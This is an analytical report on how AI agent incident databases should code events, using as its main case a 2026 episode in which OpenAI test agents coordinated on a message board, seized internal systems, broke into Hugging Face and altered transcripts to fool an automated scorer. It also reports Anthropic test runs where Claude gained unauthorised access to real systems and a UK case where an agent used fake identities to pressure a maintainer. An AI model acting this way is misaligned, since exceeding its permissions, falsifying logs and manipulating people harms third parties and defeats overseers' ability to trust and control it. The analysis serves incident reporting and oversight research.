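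A rule of one record per event must still define where an event starts and ends. On 19 July, agents running on a different model gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its agents' activity against its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. But the agents on 19 July used key material left behind by agents involved in the earlier activity, so a coder could reasonably treat the two as one episode. The start date is also debatable, since the agents first exchanged messages in May. One main record with a linked record for each victim would keep the count at one and preserve the detail.

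The number of agents involved belongs in its own field, with a stated denominator. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because these agents had impossible tasks, fewer safeguards and, in many cases, a model trained for persistence.

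Anthropic came closer to a usable rate when it reviewed its own tests. IST reports that the company checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, a rate that applies only to those test runs. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents, so the rate also depends on whether runs or incidents are counted.

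### Attacker, accident or both

The values below follow from the Agent Incident Registry's definitions and are not the registry's own coding.

| Field | Likely value | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Realized harm | Yes | A real company lost private data, so this is clear |
| Disclosure class | Safety failure | It looked like an attack in the wild until 21 July |
| Causal role | The agent | Hundreds of agents acted |
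| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | The group was more autonomous than any one agent |
| Attack surface | Unclear | The agents met through a shared software service |
| Trigger | Possibly "other" | The starting point was an impossible test task |
| Tool access | Partly known | OpenAI describes the environment's tools, such as a command line and software installation |
| Whether a safeguard held | No | OpenAI had turned some off, others failed, and staff did not act fully on an early alert |

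The last two fields are nearly always empty in the registry. For this incident, the developer published a long technical report, so a coder can at least begin to fill them in. But the safeguards field needs more than a yes or no, because a safeguard that someone turned off needs a different fix from one that an agent defeated.

The disclosure class would have changed within a week. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A coder working on 17 July would sensibly have recorded an attack by an unknown party. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no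 malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If the record dates each value, a later reader can see that the first entry fit what was known at the time.

The adversary presence field could defensibly be coded "yes" or "no". Nobody deliberately triggered the failure, so the value is "no" under the definition that suits accident research. But Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems, and its own VERIS record would list an external actor and hacking. An analyst who infers an adversary from the word "hacking" would answer "yes". Two separate fields would remove the conflict, one for whether a person deliberately caused the agent to fail and one for whether the agent acted against someone else's systems.

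The answer can change again if the record covers a single agent. Many agents joined after reading what others had posted. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. For an agent that complied, another agent's message had much the same effect as an instruction planted by an attacker. Wang and colleagues' interaction modes leave out failures that happen entirely between agents, so they cover this part of the event poorly.

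### Autonomy of one agent and of the group

A person had given each agent a test task and nobody approved its individual commands, so each fits the label "semi-autonomous" as the registry applied it to Replit's agent. But no person gave the group its project. The group set its own goals, divided the labour and had rules for stopping conflicting work, although those rules sometimes broke down. One agent, which named itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board while it was active. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

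Coding only the individual agents would miss a large part of the cause. METR judges that the group reached several milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A schema could keep recording each agent's autonomy level and add how many agents took part and whether they exchanged information or instructions. These two additions are easier to agree on than a "group autonomy" rating.

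### Four places to put the failure

| Locus | Evidence | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents cheated, and one model's training had rewarded persistence | Change the training |
| Test design | Some tasks were impossible | Check that every task can be solved |
| Isolation | A shared service connected agents to one another and to the internet | Separate the agents and limit the service |
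| Organisation | Signs in May and an alert in June did not end the testing | Decide in advance who must stop a test, and when |

Each row describes a factor that may have been necessary for the break-in, so a field that accepts only one value forces an arbitrary choice. OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, which suggests that the company also sees more than one cause. The field should allow several values, each with its own evidence.

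That evidence isn't equally independent. METR examined the agents' behaviour, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. It also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The "organisation" row therefore relies on OpenAI's account of itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July. OpenAI has little reason to invent such admissions, but it may have left out others.

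### Severity, reach and confidence

IST's scale has six levels, from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental loss of control), although IST describes it as having five. IST placed the break-in at Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from a test into real systems and several signs pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources.

IST also assigned Level 2 to Anthropic's test incidents and to a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In the UK case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, yet IST considers this the most worrying of the three cases because the agent manipulated a person. Level 2 therefore includes both a serious breach and a failed attempt. The level may be useful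 as a warning, but it can't replace a field for harm.

IST published the rating on 6 August, before METR's findings about altered transcripts came out on 26 August. For the OpenAI case, IST had listed unauthorised acquisition and a misdirected goal, but not deception. A second assessment could add deception based on METR's findings, even if nothing new had happened.

In all the incidents, IST found that some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These three conditions would probably make better fields than the level, because a coder can answer each with yes, no or unknown, and each "yes" identifies something to fix.

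A blast radius field should distinguish an account from a whole platform, because an incident's reach is easy to overstate. In its entry of 28 July, the OECD wrote that the models "breached Hugging Face and four other platforms". In an update the same day, OpenAI (2026) described four accounts on four other services, which the agents entered with login details already exposed on the internet. They only read data in two of the accounts. OpenAI later reported that agents also took control of a customer's application on a cloud service, but the service itself remained secure. Without a distinction between accounts and platforms, the same facts could be recorded as a breach of either one platform or five.

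Each field should also have its own confidence rating. Both companies agree that the break-in happened, but the motive is less settled. OpenAI first said that the agents were after the test solutions, while METR's later reading of the transcripts puts more weight on how the scoring worked. If a record stored only OpenAI's first version, readers might conclude that the fix was to protect the solutions, which would have done little about agents trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

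Logs are usually the best evidence about an agent, but these agents had learned to alter theirs. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, METR found clear signs that the command shown was not the one the agent had run. All the cases it saw were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, and it relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read the material. A confidence field for agent incidents should therefore record whether a log exists and whether the agent could have changed it.

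### Whether the law required a report

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | The break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require actual harm | 15 days | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | Before the act takes effect in January 2027 |
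| EU, AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | OpenAI reported it, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to |

As enacted, California's SB 53 covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A California State Assembly analysis notes that changes to the bill had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

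The fourth category applies, even without injury, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. The altered transcripts make it at least arguable that the event qualifies. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not false records, though the argument is weaker because the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later.

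The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader test than California's law. It covered events that gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of controls (Gluck 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). There would have been a good case for including the break-in, because the test did not require anyone to have been hurt. The governor signed the act that December under an agreement to amend it, and the amendments moved it much closer to California's law. The 72-hour deadline remains (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). A coder who applied "the RAISE definition" would need to say which version they used.

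The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its voluntary code for developers sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, ranging from two to 15 days according to Future of Life Institute (2025). OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due on 22 July for disruption of critical infrastructure, 25 July for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 4 August for serious harm to property. The OECD's first entry justifies the label "incident" by disruption of critical infrastructure but lists the harm as economic and reputational. That inconsistency hardly matters in a news database, but it could move a deadline under the code by almost two weeks.

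Whether the duty applied depends on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably puts the event outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this event was reportable but that future ones may not be. The answer may depend on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on sale. If only the internal research model had taken part, the exemption would have been easier to invoke, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm. By October the EU's AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and lawyers were still disputing how far the act reached.

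It is less clear what else OpenAI reported to the EU. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, confirms that the company reported the Hugging Face break-in but says it had filed no formal report about agents that independent researchers said had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv also says OpenAI had not reported a case in which agents used a German website as a message board, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. A "reported to a regulator" field therefore needs a date and a source, like every other field.

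The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would override state rules on incident reporting, transparency and outside audits for AI developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the laws affected would include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It warns that the override could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties. Official reports might then stop in those states, and the number recorded would fall to zero regardless of how many incidents occurred.

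### Wider reporting or a narrow threshold

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI policy research organisation published on 18 September 2026, uses the break-in as evidence that current rules are too narrow. It makes seven recommendations:

- include near misses
- include incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of serious cases
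- make it easier to trace an agent to its operator
- specify which data developers must keep
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons

Several of these would fill fields that are now empty. Hugging Face could not identify the operator for five days, and OpenAI confirmed the link only after the two companies compared stolen credentials and other traces. Data retention matters because the first messages between agents came more than two months before OpenAI made the connection, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost those messages.

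Independent investigation would help most with identifying the failure locus. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It stands by its conclusions, but says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason for this concern because it would not need an invitation.

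One argument for a narrow threshold is that it gives regulators reports they can use. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers did not write SB 53 to capture every security breach at an AI company. The governor's office added that the law was meant to be updated as threats change. NHTSA made a similar judgement about minor car crashes when it raised its reporting threshold. Developers and researchers were already looking into tens of thousands of problematic model actions in September, and a duty to report each one could bury the few that matter. Staff might also become less willing to write down problems if every note could trigger a legal deadline.

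Another alternative is private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies have an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. Private sharing could spread a warning quickly without exposing an unrepaired flaw, but the Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. Outsiders also can't classify or count incidents that are only shared privately.

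The June alert gives a rough test of the two positions. Agents had by then taken over a service inside OpenAI, with no known harm to anyone else, so only a rule that covered near misses and internal testing would have applied. Suppose the clock had started on 27 June, when staff investigated:

| Deadline | Report due | Before the break-in began on 11 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 30 June | Yes, by 11 days |
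| 5 days | 2 July | Yes, by 9 days |
| 15 days | 12 July | No |

A reporting requirement would have made someone at OpenAI decide whether the alert was reportable, and leaders who didn't know about the message board would probably have learned of it then. The report alone would not have stopped the agents, and a regulator might not have acted on it within 11 days. The case is a stronger argument for including near misses like this one, in which an agent defeats a control on a real system, than for reporting every odd action in a test. A short factual form would be enough for most near misses, with independent investigation kept for the serious ones.

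## Comparing the fields for trend detection and for prevention

Tracking trends in agent incidents requires a few broad fields whose meaning stays fixed, along with a measure of agent use. People trying to prevent a repeat need a detailed account of what the agent could do, which safeguards it encountered and why it failed. The categories in that account will change as agents do. One record can serve both purposes if it stores facts separately from the categories that coders derive from them.

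### Nine fields compared

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified failures of AI agents described in research papers and on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Two people independently coded 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from papers. Their agreement on whether the fault lay with the agent, its surroundings or both, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for GitHub and 0.79 for the papers. Agreement was lower on the detailed type of failure, chosen from a list of 65, with kappa of 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for the papers.

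*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children and tested agreement between coders on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for how the system failed. Coders had the most trouble with a few boundaries, including the one between improper and malicious use.

The table combines these results with the cases from medicine, aviation, cybersecurity, driving and AI. The agreement figures come from different statistics and materials, so small differences between rows mean little.

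| Field | Can sources fill it? | Do coders agree? | Has it survived revision? | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Usually, if the levels are broad | 0.95 on two bands; no evidence on four levels | Mixed: SAE kept its six levels, CSET redefined its three | When a person must approve or watch |
| Failure locus | Sometimes; public reports often leave the cause open | 0.71–0.79 on agent, surroundings or both; 0.65–0.72 on detailed types | Mixed: the four HFACS levels lasted, Microsoft's list grew after about a year | Who has to fix what |
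| Adversary presence | Usually | No figure; improper and malicious use are hard to separate | Yes, as the actor and action fields in VERIS | Whether to block attackers or prevent accidents |
| Blast radius | Sometimes; accounts can confuse one user's account with a whole platform | Near chance on the closest field, Scope in CVSS | No: CVSS dropped Scope | Which systems to separate |
| Reversibility | Rarely | 0.79 on a related category, "no effective repair" | No evidence | Where to require backups |
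| Realized harm | Usually as yes or no, rarely as an amount | 0.73 on the category of harm | Partly: England kept its five grades, but the counts jumped | What to investigate first |
| Confidence | Yes, from the kind of evidence | No evidence on confidence alone | No: CVSS retired its version | Whether to act now or check first |
| Route of disclosure | Usually | No evidence | No evidence | Whether two counts are comparable |
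| Exposure | Almost never for agents | Not applicable: a measurement, not a judgement | No evidence | Whether failures are becoming more frequent |

How well reviewers agree about harm depends heavily on exactly what they are asked. In the Dutch study *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, reviewers reached a kappa of 0.63 on how severe the harm was. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors gave the same answer on avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Most of that agreement was probably on cases where neither doctor saw any harm. To call harm avoidable, reviewers must also judge whether better care would have changed the outcome. A collection of agent incidents should record whether harm occurred and leave avoidability to the account of causes.

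Coders still disagree about failure locus when they have better evidence. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts used recorded traces of agents' actions to label failures in systems of several cooperating agents. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.72 on which agent was mainly responsible and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. Li and colleagues' coders reached about the same agreement on comparable questions using GitHub discussions and papers. Logs help investigators find causes, but when there are several, coders still need a rule for choosing one.

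A confidence rating is easy to record but may not help distinguish one incident record from another. Kumar and colleagues rated 457 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry as high-confidence. The type of evidence would probably vary more across records.

### What coding error does to a trend

Suppose that 10% of the incidents in a collection involve an attacker one year and 20% the next. Coders catch 80% of the true cases and wrongly include 5% of the other incidents. The recorded shares are

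year 1: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 12.5%

year 2: (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 20%.

The true share doubled, but the recorded share grew only by a factor of 1.6. The wrongly included incidents cause this difference. They add 4.5 percentage points to the recorded share in the first year and 4 in the second, which makes the relative increase smaller. The missed cases don't contribute, because coders missed the same proportion in both years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods under a fixed measurement protocol. In this calculation, only the bias from missed cases cancels out.

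Coding errors distort the figures for rare categories most. With the same coders, a true rise from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 5.75% to 6.5%, and only about 14% of the cases recorded in the category in the first year would belong there. Errors this large occur in practice. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories. When people checked samples, 93% of the labels for prompt injection were correct, but only 13% were correct for a narrow category of attacks on the databases that models search for related text.

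A new codebook changes the error rates, and the effect can be larger than a real trend:

| | True share | Cases caught | Others wrongly included | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old codebook | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Year 2, broader codebook, no real change | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Year 2, broader codebook, true share halves | 5% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
| Year 2, stricter codebook, true share doubles | 20% | 60% | 1% | 12.8% |

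Under the broader codebook, the recorded share rises by 44% when the true share hasn't changed, and it still rises slightly when the true share has halved. Under the stricter one, a doubling of the true share barely shows. Its coders miss more cases but wrongly include far fewer, so it isn't necessarily worse. However, the recorded shares aren't comparable with those from the old codebook.

Analysts who know the error rates can reverse the calculation with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the method, which in the terms used here is

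corrected share = (recorded share − share wrongly included) / (share caught − share wrongly included).

For the false rise in the second row, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, the true figure.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study used to validate the test included only 32 people without HIV. For a collection of 1,000 incidents with a recorded share of 12.5%, checking a random 200 would give a corrected share of 10%, plus or minus about five points. That might be precise enough to detect a doubling, but not most smaller changes.

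The checked records also have to resemble the rest of the collection. Lambros and Wilson checked 323 labels by hand for accuracy, all from databases of security flaws. None came from the news-based reports of AI harm in the same collection, so the correction for those reports rests on an assumption.

When nobody has measured the error rates, analysts can still check whether a trend holds under several assumed rates. *Effect of misclassification of antiretroviral treatment status*, a British study of HIV drug resistance, did this for patients recorded as never treated. Recorded resistance among them peaked at 11.3% in 2002 and fell to 7.0% in 2007, but the trend looked different when the researchers assumed that more of these patients had been treated. If a trend in agent incidents changes direction under plausible error rates, the schema's maintainers shouldn't publish it as a finding.

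### Why the two purposes need different fields

Detecting a trend means combining many records, so each field must be filled in for most of them and mean the same thing throughout. Prevention can start from a single record if it has enough detail to act on. The registry's safeguard field is filled in too rarely for statistics, but Kumar and colleagues still recommend its descriptions for looking up individual cases, because a developer can learn from one account of how a safeguard failed.

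When new technology leads to a new kind of attack, a prevention team should add a category as soon as it sees the attack, while someone maintaining a time series to detect trends should wait.

Causes can also be a good field for trends if the categories are few and the coders know the systems. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers tested and rewrote their rules on a pilot sample, then sorted 156 failures of services that run AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure and configuration. A second round of labels for 31 of the failures gave a kappa of 0.89. A company could probably track broad causes this way in its own incidents, though a public collection usually lacks the evidence.

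A clear narrow category can also be more reliable than a vague broad one. For the failures from research papers, Li and colleagues' coders agreed more on the 65 detailed types (0.72) than on the broad stage of work at which the agent failed (0.61). An average agreement score can also hide a value that coders can't apply consistently. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports a kappa of 0.76 overall but 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest. Maintainers should test coder agreement on each value before they rely on it for a trend.

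Stable fields don't guarantee a useful trend either. Whether a car was driving itself is a fairly stable category, and California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of only 0.12. The paper also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. The main problem was that only some crashes reached the news, which no codebook can correct.

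Exposure data helped interpret the database's counts. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the fall could be due to chance.

The source of each record also matters for trends. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share of records in the registry's main group that involved realized harm rose from 24% to 40%. If a single prolific research site started or stopped work, agents could therefore appear to have become more or less harmful.

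Finally, some trends depend on details that seem to matter only for prevention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts begin with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts, and what period it covers. For agents, analysts might ask in how many sessions each year a coding agent that can write to a live database deletes data without permission. To answer this, they would need the agent's permissions in every record and the number of sessions with those permissions. Collections should therefore record permissions as facts wherever they can, even if too few records include them today to show a trend.

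### A layered record

Maintainers can meet both needs by dividing each record into three layers that change at different speeds.

| Layer | Contents | Replit deletion | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and facts | Permanent number, saved sources, dates, and a plain account of the agent's actions, permissions and approvals | The agent ran destructive commands during a freeze, nobody approved them, and the customer recovered the data | When new evidence appears, with the old value kept |
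| Fixed core | Six short questions | Harm: yes. Deliberate trigger: no | Rarely, and only after dual coding |
| Derived categories | Autonomy level, failure locus, severity, and outside lists such as OWASP's | Semi-autonomous under the registry's 2026 rule | Whenever the rule or list changes, with a version number on every value |

The six core questions could be:

- Did the event harm a real party?
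- Did a person deliberately cause the failure?
- Did a person approve the action that did the harm?
- Did the effects reach anyone other than the person or organisation using the agent?
- Who first made the event public?
- What is the best evidence for it?

The first four questions take yes, no, unknown or not applicable, and the last two take a value from a short list. The third question replaces an autonomy level with a fact about the event. The fourth covers only part of blast radius, because coders did badly with the more abstract Scope field. The record can list the affected systems and their owners among the facts until someone finds a category that coders can apply consistently. Nobody has tested these questions together, so maintainers should try them on about 100 records before finalizing them.

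Exposure has to stay outside the individual incident record because it describes all use, not one failure. A collection could keep a separate yearly table of sessions or commands for each broad kind of agent. Mengesha and colleagues' ranking of evidence would suit this table. It puts direct measurement first, then a combination of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. For many kinds of agent, the correct entry at present would be "no estimate".

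Any change to the core should begin with dual coding, in which coders apply the old and new definitions to the same records. Suppose they do this for 300 recent records, and 24 move into a category while 6 move out. The new definition adds a net 18 records, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points. That is enough to show that the new definition changes the count, but not enough for a precise correction, so the chart should have a visible break at that date. A small collection can be recoded in full. Li and colleagues went back over their earlier records each time they added, renamed, split or merged a type of failure.

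Maintainers also need a rule for retiring values. They should stop assigning a value if coders can't agree on it, if nearly every record shares it, or if it names a technology that has disappeared. They should keep the value's definition in the codebook, along with the retirement date and the name of any replacement. They shouldn't reuse its code, because a program that reads the whole collection could then silently combine two meanings.

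### How the template of Sidhu and colleagues compares

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that already contains much of the first layer. The body that receives a report gives the incident an identifier, which links the initial, follow-up and final reports. Reporters describe what the system visibly did and give suspected causes separately. They mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Reports should be machine-readable, so that researchers can later add finer taxonomies. This fits well with keeping derived categories in their own layer.

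The template covers AI systems in general, and agents expose some gaps:

| Subject | In the template | Change needed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Part of a free-text description of how the system was set up | Ask whether a person approved the harmful action |
| Adversary | None of the eight suspected factors names an attacker | Add a yes, no or unknown question |
| Intended use | A list that includes facial recognition, hiring and autonomous vehicles | Add agents that run code or commands, and give the list a version number |
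| Harm | Eight options, including "other" but not "none" | Add "none" for near misses |
| Exposure | Not among the questions on the system or its impact | Collect it separately from developers |

Without a "none" option for harm, OpenAI could have reported a near miss such as the agents' takeover of a service inside the company in June 2026 only as "other" harm. In the list of suspected factors, an attacker could come under "external factors" or "user behaviour", so two reporters might describe the same prompt injection differently.

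The template is still a better starting point than Agarwal and Nene's earlier schema. That schema has 30 fields, including eight for different kinds of harm, but none for autonomy, adversary presence, confidence or exposure. It has one field for causes and no separate field for what the system visibly did.

### Burden, confidentiality and premature standards

Longer forms discourage reports, and broader reporting duties give authorities more reports to read. The layered record reduces the burden on reporters because they supply only facts, while trained coders assign the categories. Software could also supply some of the facts. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a comparison of existing reporting forms, distinguishes information that a form requests from information that the recipient collects automatically. An agent platform could attach the model version, the list of tools and the record of approvals to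 a report, which an ordinary user is unlikely to know.

That doesn't remove the work, since somebody has to build the software and pay the coders. A volunteer collection might only manage to record the facts and answer the six core questions. It would still be more useful than one with thirty mostly empty fields, because later coders could return to the facts.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. The facts that help most with prevention, such as prompts, permissions and security controls, can also expose customers or help attackers. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave logs too thin to trace what happened, and that attackers can sometimes identify people from data even after their names are removed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that developers also have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

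A collection could publish the core answers and keep sensitive facts in a restricted file for investigators. It should mark those facts as "withheld", because "unknown" would wrongly suggest that nobody has them. Reporters also need protection. Sidhu and colleagues' template includes the reporter's first name and surname, while Agarwal and Nene would collect a name and email address but redact both from the public record. Employees may not trust either arrangement if the report concerns their own company.

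When files are restricted, outsiders can't check the categories that rest on withheld facts, and a company could label embarrassing details as sensitive. An independent body with access to the files could recode a random sample each year and publish how often it disagreed with the company. Without such a check, readers should treat categories based on withheld facts as the company's own account.

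The remaining objection is that it's too early to standardise anything, and Li and colleagues' pilot supports it. Their coders' initial kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases, so standardising that first codebook would have locked in its ambiguities. Sidhu and colleagues present their template as a starting point, not a final specification. They also distinguish taxonomies, several of which can coexist, from definitions, which cause practical trouble when they conflict because they determine who has a legal duty to report.

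Waiting also loses information, because later taxonomies can't sort today's incidents by facts nobody recorded. Maintainers could agree now on identifiers, dates, missing-value codes and a short list of facts, while leaving failure locus, severity and blast radius open to competing schemes. They could then add a category to the core once independent coders had applied it consistently to real records.
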